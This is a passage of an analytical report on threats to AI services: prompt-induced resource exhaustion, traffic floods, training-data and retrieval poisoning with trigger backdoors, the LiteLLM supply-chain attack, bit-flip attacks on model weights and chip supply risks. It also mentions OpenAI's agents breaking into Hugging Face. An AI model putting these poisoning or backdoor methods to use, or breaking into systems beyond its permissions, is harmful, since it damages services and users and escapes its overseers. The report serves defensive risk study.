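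Li and colleagues exhausted an even smaller system, a server with four consumer graphics cards. They sent it ten malicious requests a minute, and after about 80 requests it ran out of memory and many requests failed. They write in their summary that throughput can fall to 1% of normal, and the same passage mentions commercial services. But according to their ethics statement, they ran all the stress tests on university hardware and sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries.

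In those trials, a prompt succeeded if it produced an answer of at least 4,096 tokens. Finding such a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 10 cents. The resulting answer would cost about 4 cents and could be less than half as long as Gemini 3's average answer to a competition maths problem.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, malicious requests made up 10% of the total but consumed 64% of the computing time, roughly halving the number of ordinary requests the server could handle. Each malicious request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one, so of every 100 requests, the 10 malicious ones used about 160 units of time and the other 90 used 90. However, the simulated server handled one request at a time. With continuous batching, the long answers would still use a lot of computing time, but other users would spend much less time waiting for them.

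### Ordinary traffic floods

A traffic flood relies on volume instead. Many machines, often hijacked ones, send junk traffic to a service at once and overload its network links, gateways or login system. Junk that doesn't get past the login never reaches the accelerators, but it can still keep real users out.

The clearest case at an AI company is still from November 2023, when OpenAI attributed intermittent outages of ChatGPT and its API to abnormal traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group.

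In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so part of the trouble may have come from a surge in genuine demand, which can look much like an attack from outside.

No AI provider seems to have publicly confirmed a successful flood in 2026, though companies have little reason to announce floods they repel. A large outage is weak evidence of an attack. During the overlapping outages of 3 September, Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its highest count for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. But none of the causes that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI gave involved an attack, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms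 hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

### What the defences cost honest users

Providers can defend against all of these attacks by refusing, shortening or delaying some of the work, but some honest customers want the same kind of work that an attacker would request.

| Attack | Defence | Harm to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Very long answers | a limit on tokens per answer | proofs, reports and programs break off early |
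| Many long answers for one customer | a quota on tokens or memory | heavy users run out |
| Filling a server's memory | admission control, which holds back large requests while memory is short | people with long documents wait longest |
| Long answers that delay short ones | separate queues, or turns of limited length | long jobs take longer |
| Puzzles hidden in web pages | filters on the retrieved text | a filter may delete facts that the answer needs |
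| Poisoned fine-tuning data | checks on the data and a lower token limit | some customised models can't write long documents |
| Traffic flood | filters and rate limits in front of the service | the filters block some real users |

Token limits are a simple defence, but they can also cut off legitimate answers. On the small server that Li and colleagues attacked, a limit of 256 tokens per answer did not prevent the slowdown. A limit of 128 did, but that allows only about 100 words. Larger systems can allow much longer answers. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, lowering the limit from about 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the attackers' share of computing time from 64% to 27%. The lower limit would also have cut off many answers to competition maths problems, which averaged about 12,000 tokens across the ten models.

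A gentler defense is to make requests take turns. Li and colleagues tried a scheduler that let each request produce 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker, but several attackers at once could still fill the queue. It would also slow legitimate long answers, since one of 20,000 tokens would have to rejoin the queue 19 times. Running long jobs on separate machines would better protect people with short questions, but the provider would have to pay for capacity that sometimes sits idle.

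Quotas work only if the provider knows who is behind each account. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can get around per-account limits by spreading requests over many accounts. A memory quota for each real customer would prevent any one customer from filling the server's memory. But a company with thousands of employees on one contract also counts as one customer, and it may need a far larger quota than a private user. The provider has to trust the company to protect its accounts, because a thief who gets into one of them could use the company's quota.

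## Can poisoned data or a compromised software package disable a model?

Poisoned data or a compromised software package could disable a model, but the best-known recent attack of this kind led to theft instead. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use. Hackers used that code to get into Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading developers. None of the reports on the attack describes an AI service going offline as a result.

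Tampering with data or code can stop a service, make its answers worse without anyone noticing, or let the attacker steal from it. These harms need different defences, though news reports often lump them together. Restoring an older version works well against an outage, but much less well against unnoticed errors or theft.

### From web page to answer

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples, many of them written or graded by paid experts. A deployed model may also look up documents while answering a question (retrieval). An attacker can plant bad material at any of these stages, and material planted earlier is harder to remove.

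| Stage | Typical material | Sources that many developers share | How to get rid of bad material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | web pages, encyclopaedias, books | Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl | retrain from a clean checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | model answers and grades from experts | suppliers such as Mercor | repeat the fine-tuning |
| Retrieval | search results, a company's own files | search engines, Wikipedia | delete or block the document |

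A deployed model answers from its weights, so it would keep working even if a training source such as Wikipedia vanished. The danger of a shared source is that it can pass the same bad data to several competing models that could otherwise replace one another.

Developers' reliance on any one source varies widely. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied collection. Developers may also rely on the same tools. When the researchers monitored downloads of public image datasets, about three-quarters of the requests came from a single download program.

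### What $60 would have bought

Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could get bad data into a training set, which earlier research had mostly assumed. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, so an attacker could buy them and replace the images. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

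The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the images. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

To measure the possible damage, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those images for $1,000 in total. The model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

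The $60 therefore buys control of a small part of the data. The attacks that did damage in tests assumed a larger budget, and they changed how a model treated particular images but did not disable it.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and any vandalism in a copy stays there after volunteers correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, so they don't expect anyone to reach it.

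One defence is to publish a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. However, harmless changes such as resizing an image also change the hash. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so requiring a match would have discarded the other 62%. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each copy back for a day so that moderators' corrections could reach it. Within a day, volunteers undo about 90% of the vandalism they eventually catch, compared with only half within five minutes.

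### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they are trained on the most text.

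They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger, which in this case was writing gibberish.

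The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

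A model with the gibberish backdoor still works for everyone whose conversation doesn't contain the trigger. An attacker who typed the trigger would spoil only their own conversation. To harm other users, the attacker would have to get it into those users' conversations, for example by putting it on web pages that the model looks up. A common word as the trigger would affect many more users, but the developer would probably notice the gibberish in the first round of tests. The experiment is therefore evidence of a hidden fault that someone could exploit later, and much weaker evidence that poisoning could take a whole service down.

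The study also does not show that the backdoor would survive in a finished frontier model. Developers train their models extensively after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would persist through that training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German faded as they continued training on clean text. Earlier evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining.

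The models were also small by current standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as were used for the largest model in the experiment. The result held over a wide enough range that it may well apply to larger models, but no frontier developer seems to have published a test on a full-size model.

Getting the documents into the training data may be harder than writing them. Developers filter web text for quality, and a page that ends in hundreds of random tokens should be easy to reject. Documents that teach a model to write subtly faulty code could look much more natural, but Souly and colleagues did not test how many an attacker would need.

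An attempt to poison a model could be very cheap, but the cost of succeeding is unknown. At $60 for 41,000 images, 250 images would cost about 37 cents. The other experiment used 250 text documents, so that price may not apply, and neither experiment involved getting poisoned data past a frontier developer's filters.

### Poisoning what the model looks up

An attacker can plant a document where a deployed model will retrieve it, without tampering with the model's training. In the best-known test, PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024), researchers added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Planted documents can also make answers much longer, as with the hidden puzzles in the previous section.

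This kind of poisoning works on questions the attacker has anticipated. At five texts per question, corrupting the answers to a million questions would take 5 million texts, which somebody would probably notice. The attack is better suited to misleading people about a particular company or medicine than to stopping a service.

Recovery is also much easier than after poisoned pretraining, because the operator can delete the document without changing the model. If the problem is widespread, the operator can turn off retrieval and have the model answer from its weights, though its information will be less current. But the operator first has to notice that the answers are wrong, and a single false answer rarely triggers an alert.

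### LiteLLM: a theft that a bug gave away

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main public store of software packages for the programming language Python.)

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. The attackers then stole the credentials for publishing new releases from the environment where the scanner ran.

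The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched every machine that installed them for more credentials, including cloud keys and database passwords, and sent what they found to the attackers. The malware was apparently not meant to break anything, but a bug made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine at the AI company FutureSearch. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the theft if the attackers had written better code.

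PyPI reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes doesn't fit this or the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, in which FutureSearch discovered the versions 69 minutes after the first upload. The downloads averaged about 780 a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 installations of LiteLLM in a normal minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. There were fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

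To stop the theft, PyPI blocked downloads of every version of LiteLLM, including the safe ones. It had lifted the block by 20:15 UTC, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), so the block lasted up to about seven hours. Programs that were already running could keep running. But a service that downloaded LiteLLM from PyPI each time it started a new machine could not have added capacity during the block, which made the block a bigger threat to its availability than the malware.

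Recovery took longer. LiteLLM stopped all new releases and published the next clean version on 30 March, six days later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its staff compared earlier releases with the original source code and found no tampering. They also replaced their publishing credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's security firm. Dholakia and Jaff describe a new release process that separates security scans from publishing and uses credentials that expire quickly.

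Every affected user had to do some of this too. LiteLLM told users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and replace it, even if they had removed the bad version, because the attackers might already have copied the keys.

### Mercor: who paused work?

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. On 31 March, it confirmed that hackers had broken in through the LiteLLM compromise. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim. Mercor said it was one of thousands.

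A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including source code, from Mercor. Lawsuits allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings and facial data. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor disputes what it calls the speculative claims in the lawsuits. The hackers may also have learned how Mercor's customers train their models. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Mercor paid a ransom, but its only source is an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

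Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, and a spokesperson later confirmed the pause. Contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI continued its Mercor projects in the meantime and said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to LLMBase's *Meta pauses Mercor partnership after data breach exposes AI training secrets*, which relays a Wired report.

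The pause affected work on future models, not the ones already in use. Meta still announced a new model, Muse Spark, in April, but this proves little because Meta had presumably collected most of the training data before the breach. Other firms sell similar data, so a developer that loses Mercor probably faces a delay and some extra cost. Mercor's business recovered well. By July it was discussing an investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers.

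An intruder at such a supplier could also alter the data instead of copying it, which would be more worrying. Souly and colleagues say that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this less than poisoning of the web. None of the reports on Mercor describes altered data.

### If everyone downloads from one hub

Developers of open models usually publish the weights on a model hub, a website from which anyone can download them. Hugging Face is the largest. Smaller companies that build services on open models often depend on hubs, while ChatGPT and Claude depend little on them because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of those models themselves.

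The hub is a single point of failure for them only if their machines download the weights every time they start. A company that keeps its own copy can run without the hub indefinitely. Qwen3-8B, the small open model from the previous section, takes up about 16 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of around 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a spare copy costs about 32 cents a month to store. There seem to have been no public reports of interrupted downloads when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

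Replacing a popular file on the hub could do more harm than taking the hub offline, because companies would install the bad version without knowing it. A company can protect itself by recording the hash of the version it has tested and refusing any other, but then it won't receive corrections automatically.

### Why an old version may not be a clean one

Version pinning tells a system to install one exact version of a package instead of the newest. People who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the software, escaped the March attack because the image pinned its packages. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after something goes wrong.

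| Harm | When does the owner find out? | Does an old version help? |
|---|---|---|
| The service stops | usually within minutes | yes, if the owner can reach a working copy |
| Its answers get worse | perhaps after months, perhaps never | only if the copy is older than the tampering |
| An attacker steals data or keys | often after the theft is complete | no; the owner must replace the keys, and the data can't be recalled |

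These methods work best when a bad update stops a service, because the failure is obvious and the previous day's version is probably fine. The owner still needs a copy that doesn't depend on the public store, because during PyPI's block, a pinned version of LiteLLM was as hard to download as the newest one. The owner also has to prevent the bad version from coming back, as one did at OpenAI on 25 July 2026.

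When the harm is gradual or hidden, nobody knows when to roll back or how far. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers after 60 that someone altered its fine-tuning data, every backup it still has contains the alteration. Pinning can make this worse by keeping the bad version in place. A hash doesn't help, because it shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, and the file may already have been bad.

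A developer can catch a general decline by asking each new version of a model the same few thousand questions and comparing the scores. But a backdoor is designed to escape this kind of test, since the questions are unlikely to contain its trigger. A developer that finds a backdoor in a pretrained model may have to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data was added and repeat months of training. With records of which documents were used in training, and when, the developer could at least identify the right checkpoint.

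PyPI also recommends a cooldown, or refusing any version less than, say, three days old. This would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked within hours. But a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. It also helps only if someone discovers the problem during those three days. In March, the malware was discovered because a company installed the new version immediately and its machine crashed. Security researchers who scan new packages might have found it anyway, but less noticeable malware could go undetected until after the cooldown.

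## Which hardware has no quick substitute?

The factories that make advanced AI chips would take years to replace, but an AI service can run for a long time on the chips it already has. Changing a single number in memory is sometimes enough to make a model write gibberish, though this damage usually takes only minutes to repair.

### One number among billions

Most of a language model's billions of weights matter very little individually. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a few exceptions, which they call super weights. When they zeroed one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, the model's average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, not far above guessing on most of them. When they instead removed 7,000 of the largest other weights, the score fell by less than one percentage point.

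A super weight matters because it sits in an early layer of the model, where it multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one. Shortcuts between layers then carry this signal through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. The signal seems to help suppress very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the signal artificially recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the signal explains only part of the super weight's effect.

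Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any one model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models but saw no effect in five others, and concluded that it is not universal. But they chose the weights in those other five by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the weights that produce the enormous signal. Size alone doesn't reliably identify super weights, since some of the 7,000 harmless weights in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight. Those five models may therefore have undiscovered super weights.

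Many larger models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and only a few of them process each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. This dependence is less extreme than Llama-7B's on a single weight, because each expert contains tens of millions of weights.

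### Changing bits on a shared GPU

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, some of which affect its value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most important bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to change.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. A single flip could cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80%. All five designs date from 2012 to 2016, so the experiment is weak evidence about current language models.

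The attacker has to run their own code on the same GPU as the victim, so someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't carry out the attack. The researchers also assumed that error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data, which let the GPU repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), GPUs of this type commonly come with ECC off, and cloud customers can turn it off. Using ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

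Several stronger attacks followed in 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare them with their own.

| Attack | GPUs | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | yes |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | yes |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | yes |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | yes |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | about 73,000 to 378,000 | no, in a test on the A6000 |

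With ECC on, GPUThor crashed the A6000 about once an hour. The GPU then needs a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. If the attacker can start again after every reset, with about 1.02 hours between crashes and 0.3 hours for each recovery, the GPU is available 1.02 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 77% of the time and down for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the errors had also used up the spare rows in one part of the card's memory, which made the card eligible for replacement as defective. GPUThor could also give the attacker control of the host computer, although preparing that attack with ECC on took about four days.

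This attack probably poses little risk to the largest AI services for now. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most accelerators at large AI sites. Newer server GPUs can also confine a memory error to the program that triggered it, so other customers' programs keep running. A small company that shares an older card with other customers is more exposed, but it could avoid sharing by renting the whole card.

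To damage a model efficiently, an attacker also needs to know which bits matter. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated flips in three small open models, one bit at a time. They used five methods to choose 64 bits in each model. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved Mistral-7B's accuracy, but none did so in Gemma-2-2B. Another method found three such bits in Gemma.

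The same positions were often harmful in image-reading models built on these language models. A company that builds on a public model may therefore inherit its weak points. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether a real attack could reach the bits they chose, and an attacker would have to steal a closed model's weights before searching them.

Larger models may tolerate more damage. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 bit flips left a model with 1.5 billion parameters at about 5% accuracy, while one with 70 billion still reached 58%.

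### Why reloading usually fixes it

A flipped bit damages only the copy of the weights in that GPU's memory. The file in storage is intact, so the operator can reload it, as Wang and colleagues did before every test. At 2 gigabytes a second, a 16-gigabyte model loads in 8 seconds and a one-terabyte model in a little over 8 minutes. Other running copies of the model can answer users in the meantime.

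Severe damage is easy to notice. For 60 of the 64 bits that one method chose in Llama-2-7B, flipping the bit made the model answer at least 90% of multiple-choice questions with something other than A, B, C or D. Milder symptoms could go unnoticed for longer. After Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, the model could barely predict ordinary text but still got 60.5% of a set of school science questions right, down from 73.3%. An operator who monitored only such questions might underestimate the damage. Comparing the weights in memory with the original file would reveal it.

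Reloading the model doesn't help for long if the attacker still has access to the GPU or the memory is faulty. The operator then has to move the model to another GPU and, if the first one is broken, buy a replacement.

### Few suppliers for every chip

Few companies supply replacement chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD sell or rent out different accelerators, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main processors for all four. Anthropic uses chips from all four companies, so renting them from several clouds doesn't remove its dependence on TSMC.

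TSMC's most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Servers also need a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small chip that monitors conditions such as temperature and power, even when the rest of the server is off. ASPEED's share in the table comes from Harris and Harris, and the other figures are rough industry estimates.

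| Part | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Time to replace lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC | about 90% | three to five years for a new factory |
| EUV machines | ASML | all | a year or more from order to delivery, if ASML's own factory still works |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all | about two years or more for a new factory |
| BMCs | ASPEED | 70% | probably months, to redesign and test server boards for another chip |

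The construction times for factories apply only if the builders can get the machines and trained staff. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to mass production. If a disaster destroyed several factories at once, their owners would also have to compete for the same EUV machines.

Harris and Harris don't explain how ASPEED's 70% share was measured, so the exact figure is uncertain. A BMC is cheap compared with the accelerators in the same server, but a manufacturer can't finish the server without one. BMCs are probably easier to substitute than processors, because they do simpler work and recent Nvidia systems put them on a separate module.

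Harris and Harris worry more about tampering than about a shortage. A hidden flaw in such a common controller could cause servers in many data centres to fail. They expect China to target ASPEED, but their public text contains no example of a successful attack on it.

A country can also cause a shortage by keeping equipment for itself. Harris and Harris expect China to divert generators, transformers and other equipment to its own AI projects and let buyers blame the delays on high demand. This would cost China little, and it would be hard to prove because high demand does cause long delays.

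### A third of the world's helium

In 2026, the war in the Gulf disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories need. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of liquefied natural gas (LNG). It stopped LNG production in early March after drone attacks. On 18 March, missile strikes on its gas facilities cut its LNG capacity by 17%, possibly for up to five years, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which stopped shipments. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the attack threatened global technology supply chains.

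The feared helium shortage had not reached chip factories by late June. Open-market helium prices more than doubled early in the war, but Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production and TSMC expected no significant effect, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) had predicted no immediate threat. Chipmakers had long-term contracts with a range of suppliers, which could draw on helium stored in underground caverns.

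Chipmakers could also outbid almost everyone else for helium. They use about a quarter of the world's supply. If a third of that supply disappeared, chipmakers could keep using as much as they do now if all other users cut their combined use by 44%, from 75 to 42 of every 100 units now supplied. Stored helium would reduce that cut, but any remaining shortage would fall on users with less money, which may include hospitals that need helium for MRI scanners.

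A longer crisis might have had a worse outcome. Qatar Financial Centre warned that chipmaking could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted through the end of summer. South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the world's HBM, imports more than half of its helium from Qatar. By late June, though, Qatar was preparing to resume LNG shipments.

If TSMC lost its main factories, AI companies would mostly be bidding against one another for the few advanced processors that remained, because there is no large reserve or second source. Helium is a poor guide to such a loss, since several countries produce it and it can be stored in bulk in a cavern.

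### How fast would a fleet shrink?

If all of those factories stopped tomorrow, data centre owners would immediately stop adding capacity, but they would lose existing capacity only as their chips failed.

Meta published a useful count of failures from training its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs and their memory caused about 220 unexpected interruptions on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s. The annual rate is therefore:

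220 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

The table shows how much of a fleet would be left if every such failure were permanent, and how much if only about one in three were.

| Time without replacements | All failures permanent (9.1% a year) | One in three permanent (3% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 97% |
| 2 years | 83% | 94% |
| 3 years | 75% | 91% |
| 5 years | 62% | 86% |

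The first column is probably too pessimistic for the early years, because a reset or repair fixes many faults. The one-in-three share is only illustrative. Both columns may be too optimistic for later years if chips fail more often as they age.

How the owner handles broken servers could matter more than the failure rate. Many servers hold eight accelerators. If one dead chip disabled the whole server and nobody swapped parts, only 0.909^8 ≈ 47% of these servers would still be running after a year. Technicians could keep the loss close to 9% by moving working chips from broken servers into others.

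Without new chips, a company would be hurt sooner by missing its planned growth than by losing the chips it already has. A company that has 100 units of capacity and plans to double it within a year would end the year with 91 units instead of 200. It could probably keep its current users but would have to turn away new ones or give up much of its research.

Serving customers accounts for 27% of Anthropic's computing spending. If it also requires 27% of the company's chips, and Anthropic stopped all its research, a fleet shrinking by 9.1% a year could meet constant demand for almost 14 years. Demand is growing quickly, so the real period would be far shorter. Users couldn't avoid rationing just by switching to a rival, because its chips would almost certainly have come from TSMC too.

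## How are these risks assessed?

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from how often each part fails and how the parts fit together. Sabotage is harder to assess, because the attacker chooses which parts fail and can change plans when the owner adds a defence. Analysts therefore look for the worst damage that a given number of successful strikes could do. Both methods need a map of the service's parts and how they connect, which outsiders don't have for any of the big AI services.

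### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as "users get no answers", and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all have to happen together. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator. NASA came to it late because, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that it discouraged NASA from doing more until after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

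A hypothetical chat service has one login system, two database servers and two sites. Either server can handle the full load alone, and so can either site, but a site stops if it loses power or cooling. The login system is down 0.01% of the time, and each database server is down 0.5% of the time. At each site, power is down 0.2% of the time, and cooling is also down 0.2% of the time.

An analyst can use the tree to find this service's six minimal cut sets. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines minimal cut sets as the smallest sets of events that together cause the unwanted event.

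| Minimal cut set | Share of time when everything in it is down |
|---|---|
| the login system | 0.01% |
| both database servers | 0.0025% |
| power at both sites | 0.0004% |
| cooling at both sites | 0.0004% |
| power at site A, cooling at site B | 0.0004% |
| cooling at site A, power at site B | 0.0004% |

Total downtime is about 0.0141%, or 74 minutes a year. The login system causes 71% of that, although it is 50 times more reliable than either database server. Replacing the least reliable parts first would therefore leave the largest source of downtime in place.

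The list also helps the analyst find mistakes in the tree. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, recommends checking the list for missing single points of failure and for symmetry. The two sites here are identical, so if the list included the fifth cut set but not the sixth, the analyst would have left something out of the tree.

But a fault tree contains only the dependencies that somebody thought of. Few analysts would have foreseen that Microsoft's July 2026 rollback would depend on the connection it was meant to restore.

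### The arithmetic of shared failures

Multiplying the probabilities within a cut set is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a service runs in three zones, needs only one of them, and each is down 0.5% of the time. If the zones fail independently, all three are down together for this share of the time:

0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125

That is 0.0000125%, or about 4 seconds a year. Now suppose that 5% of each zone's downtime comes from events that disable all three at once:

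0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025

That is 0.025%, or a little over two hours a year, which is 2,000 times more.

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, one of several methods in PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*. Beta is the shared fraction, here 5%. A fourth zone would reduce the 4 seconds to a fiftieth of a second but leave the two hours unchanged. Shared outages would total 26 minutes a year if beta were 1%, and more than four hours if it were 10%. The result therefore depends mainly on beta, which is hard to measure because several zones rarely fail at once. Nobody seems to have published a value for an AI service.

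The model is also crude because it only covers a zone failing alone or all zones failing together. In March 2026, Iranian drones impaired two of AWS's three zones in the UAE, which fits neither case. More detailed models include a separate event for each combination of zones that could fail together. For three zones, that means three pairs and one group of three, and the analyst needs data on all four.

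### Why an attacker breaks the probabilities

Accidents leave both database servers in the hypothetical service down at once only 0.0025% of the time. An attacker who can disable both doesn't need them to fail by chance, so that figure doesn't measure the risk of sabotage. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, make this argument against judging a system safe because its cut sets are unlikely to fail.

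An analyst could instead try to estimate the probability of an attack, but the track record is too short. Suppose ten large AI services had each run for three years without a successful act of sabotage. That record would be unsurprising if the yearly risk for each service were one in a thousand, but it would also be possible, though unlikely, if the risk were one in ten, because 0.9^30 is about 4%. The risk can also change suddenly if a war begins.

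Brown and colleagues, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, therefore set likelihood aside and calculate the worst case. In their attacker-defender model, the attacker first disables a limited number of components. The operator then runs whatever is left as well as possible. The analyst searches for the attack that leaves the operator worst off:

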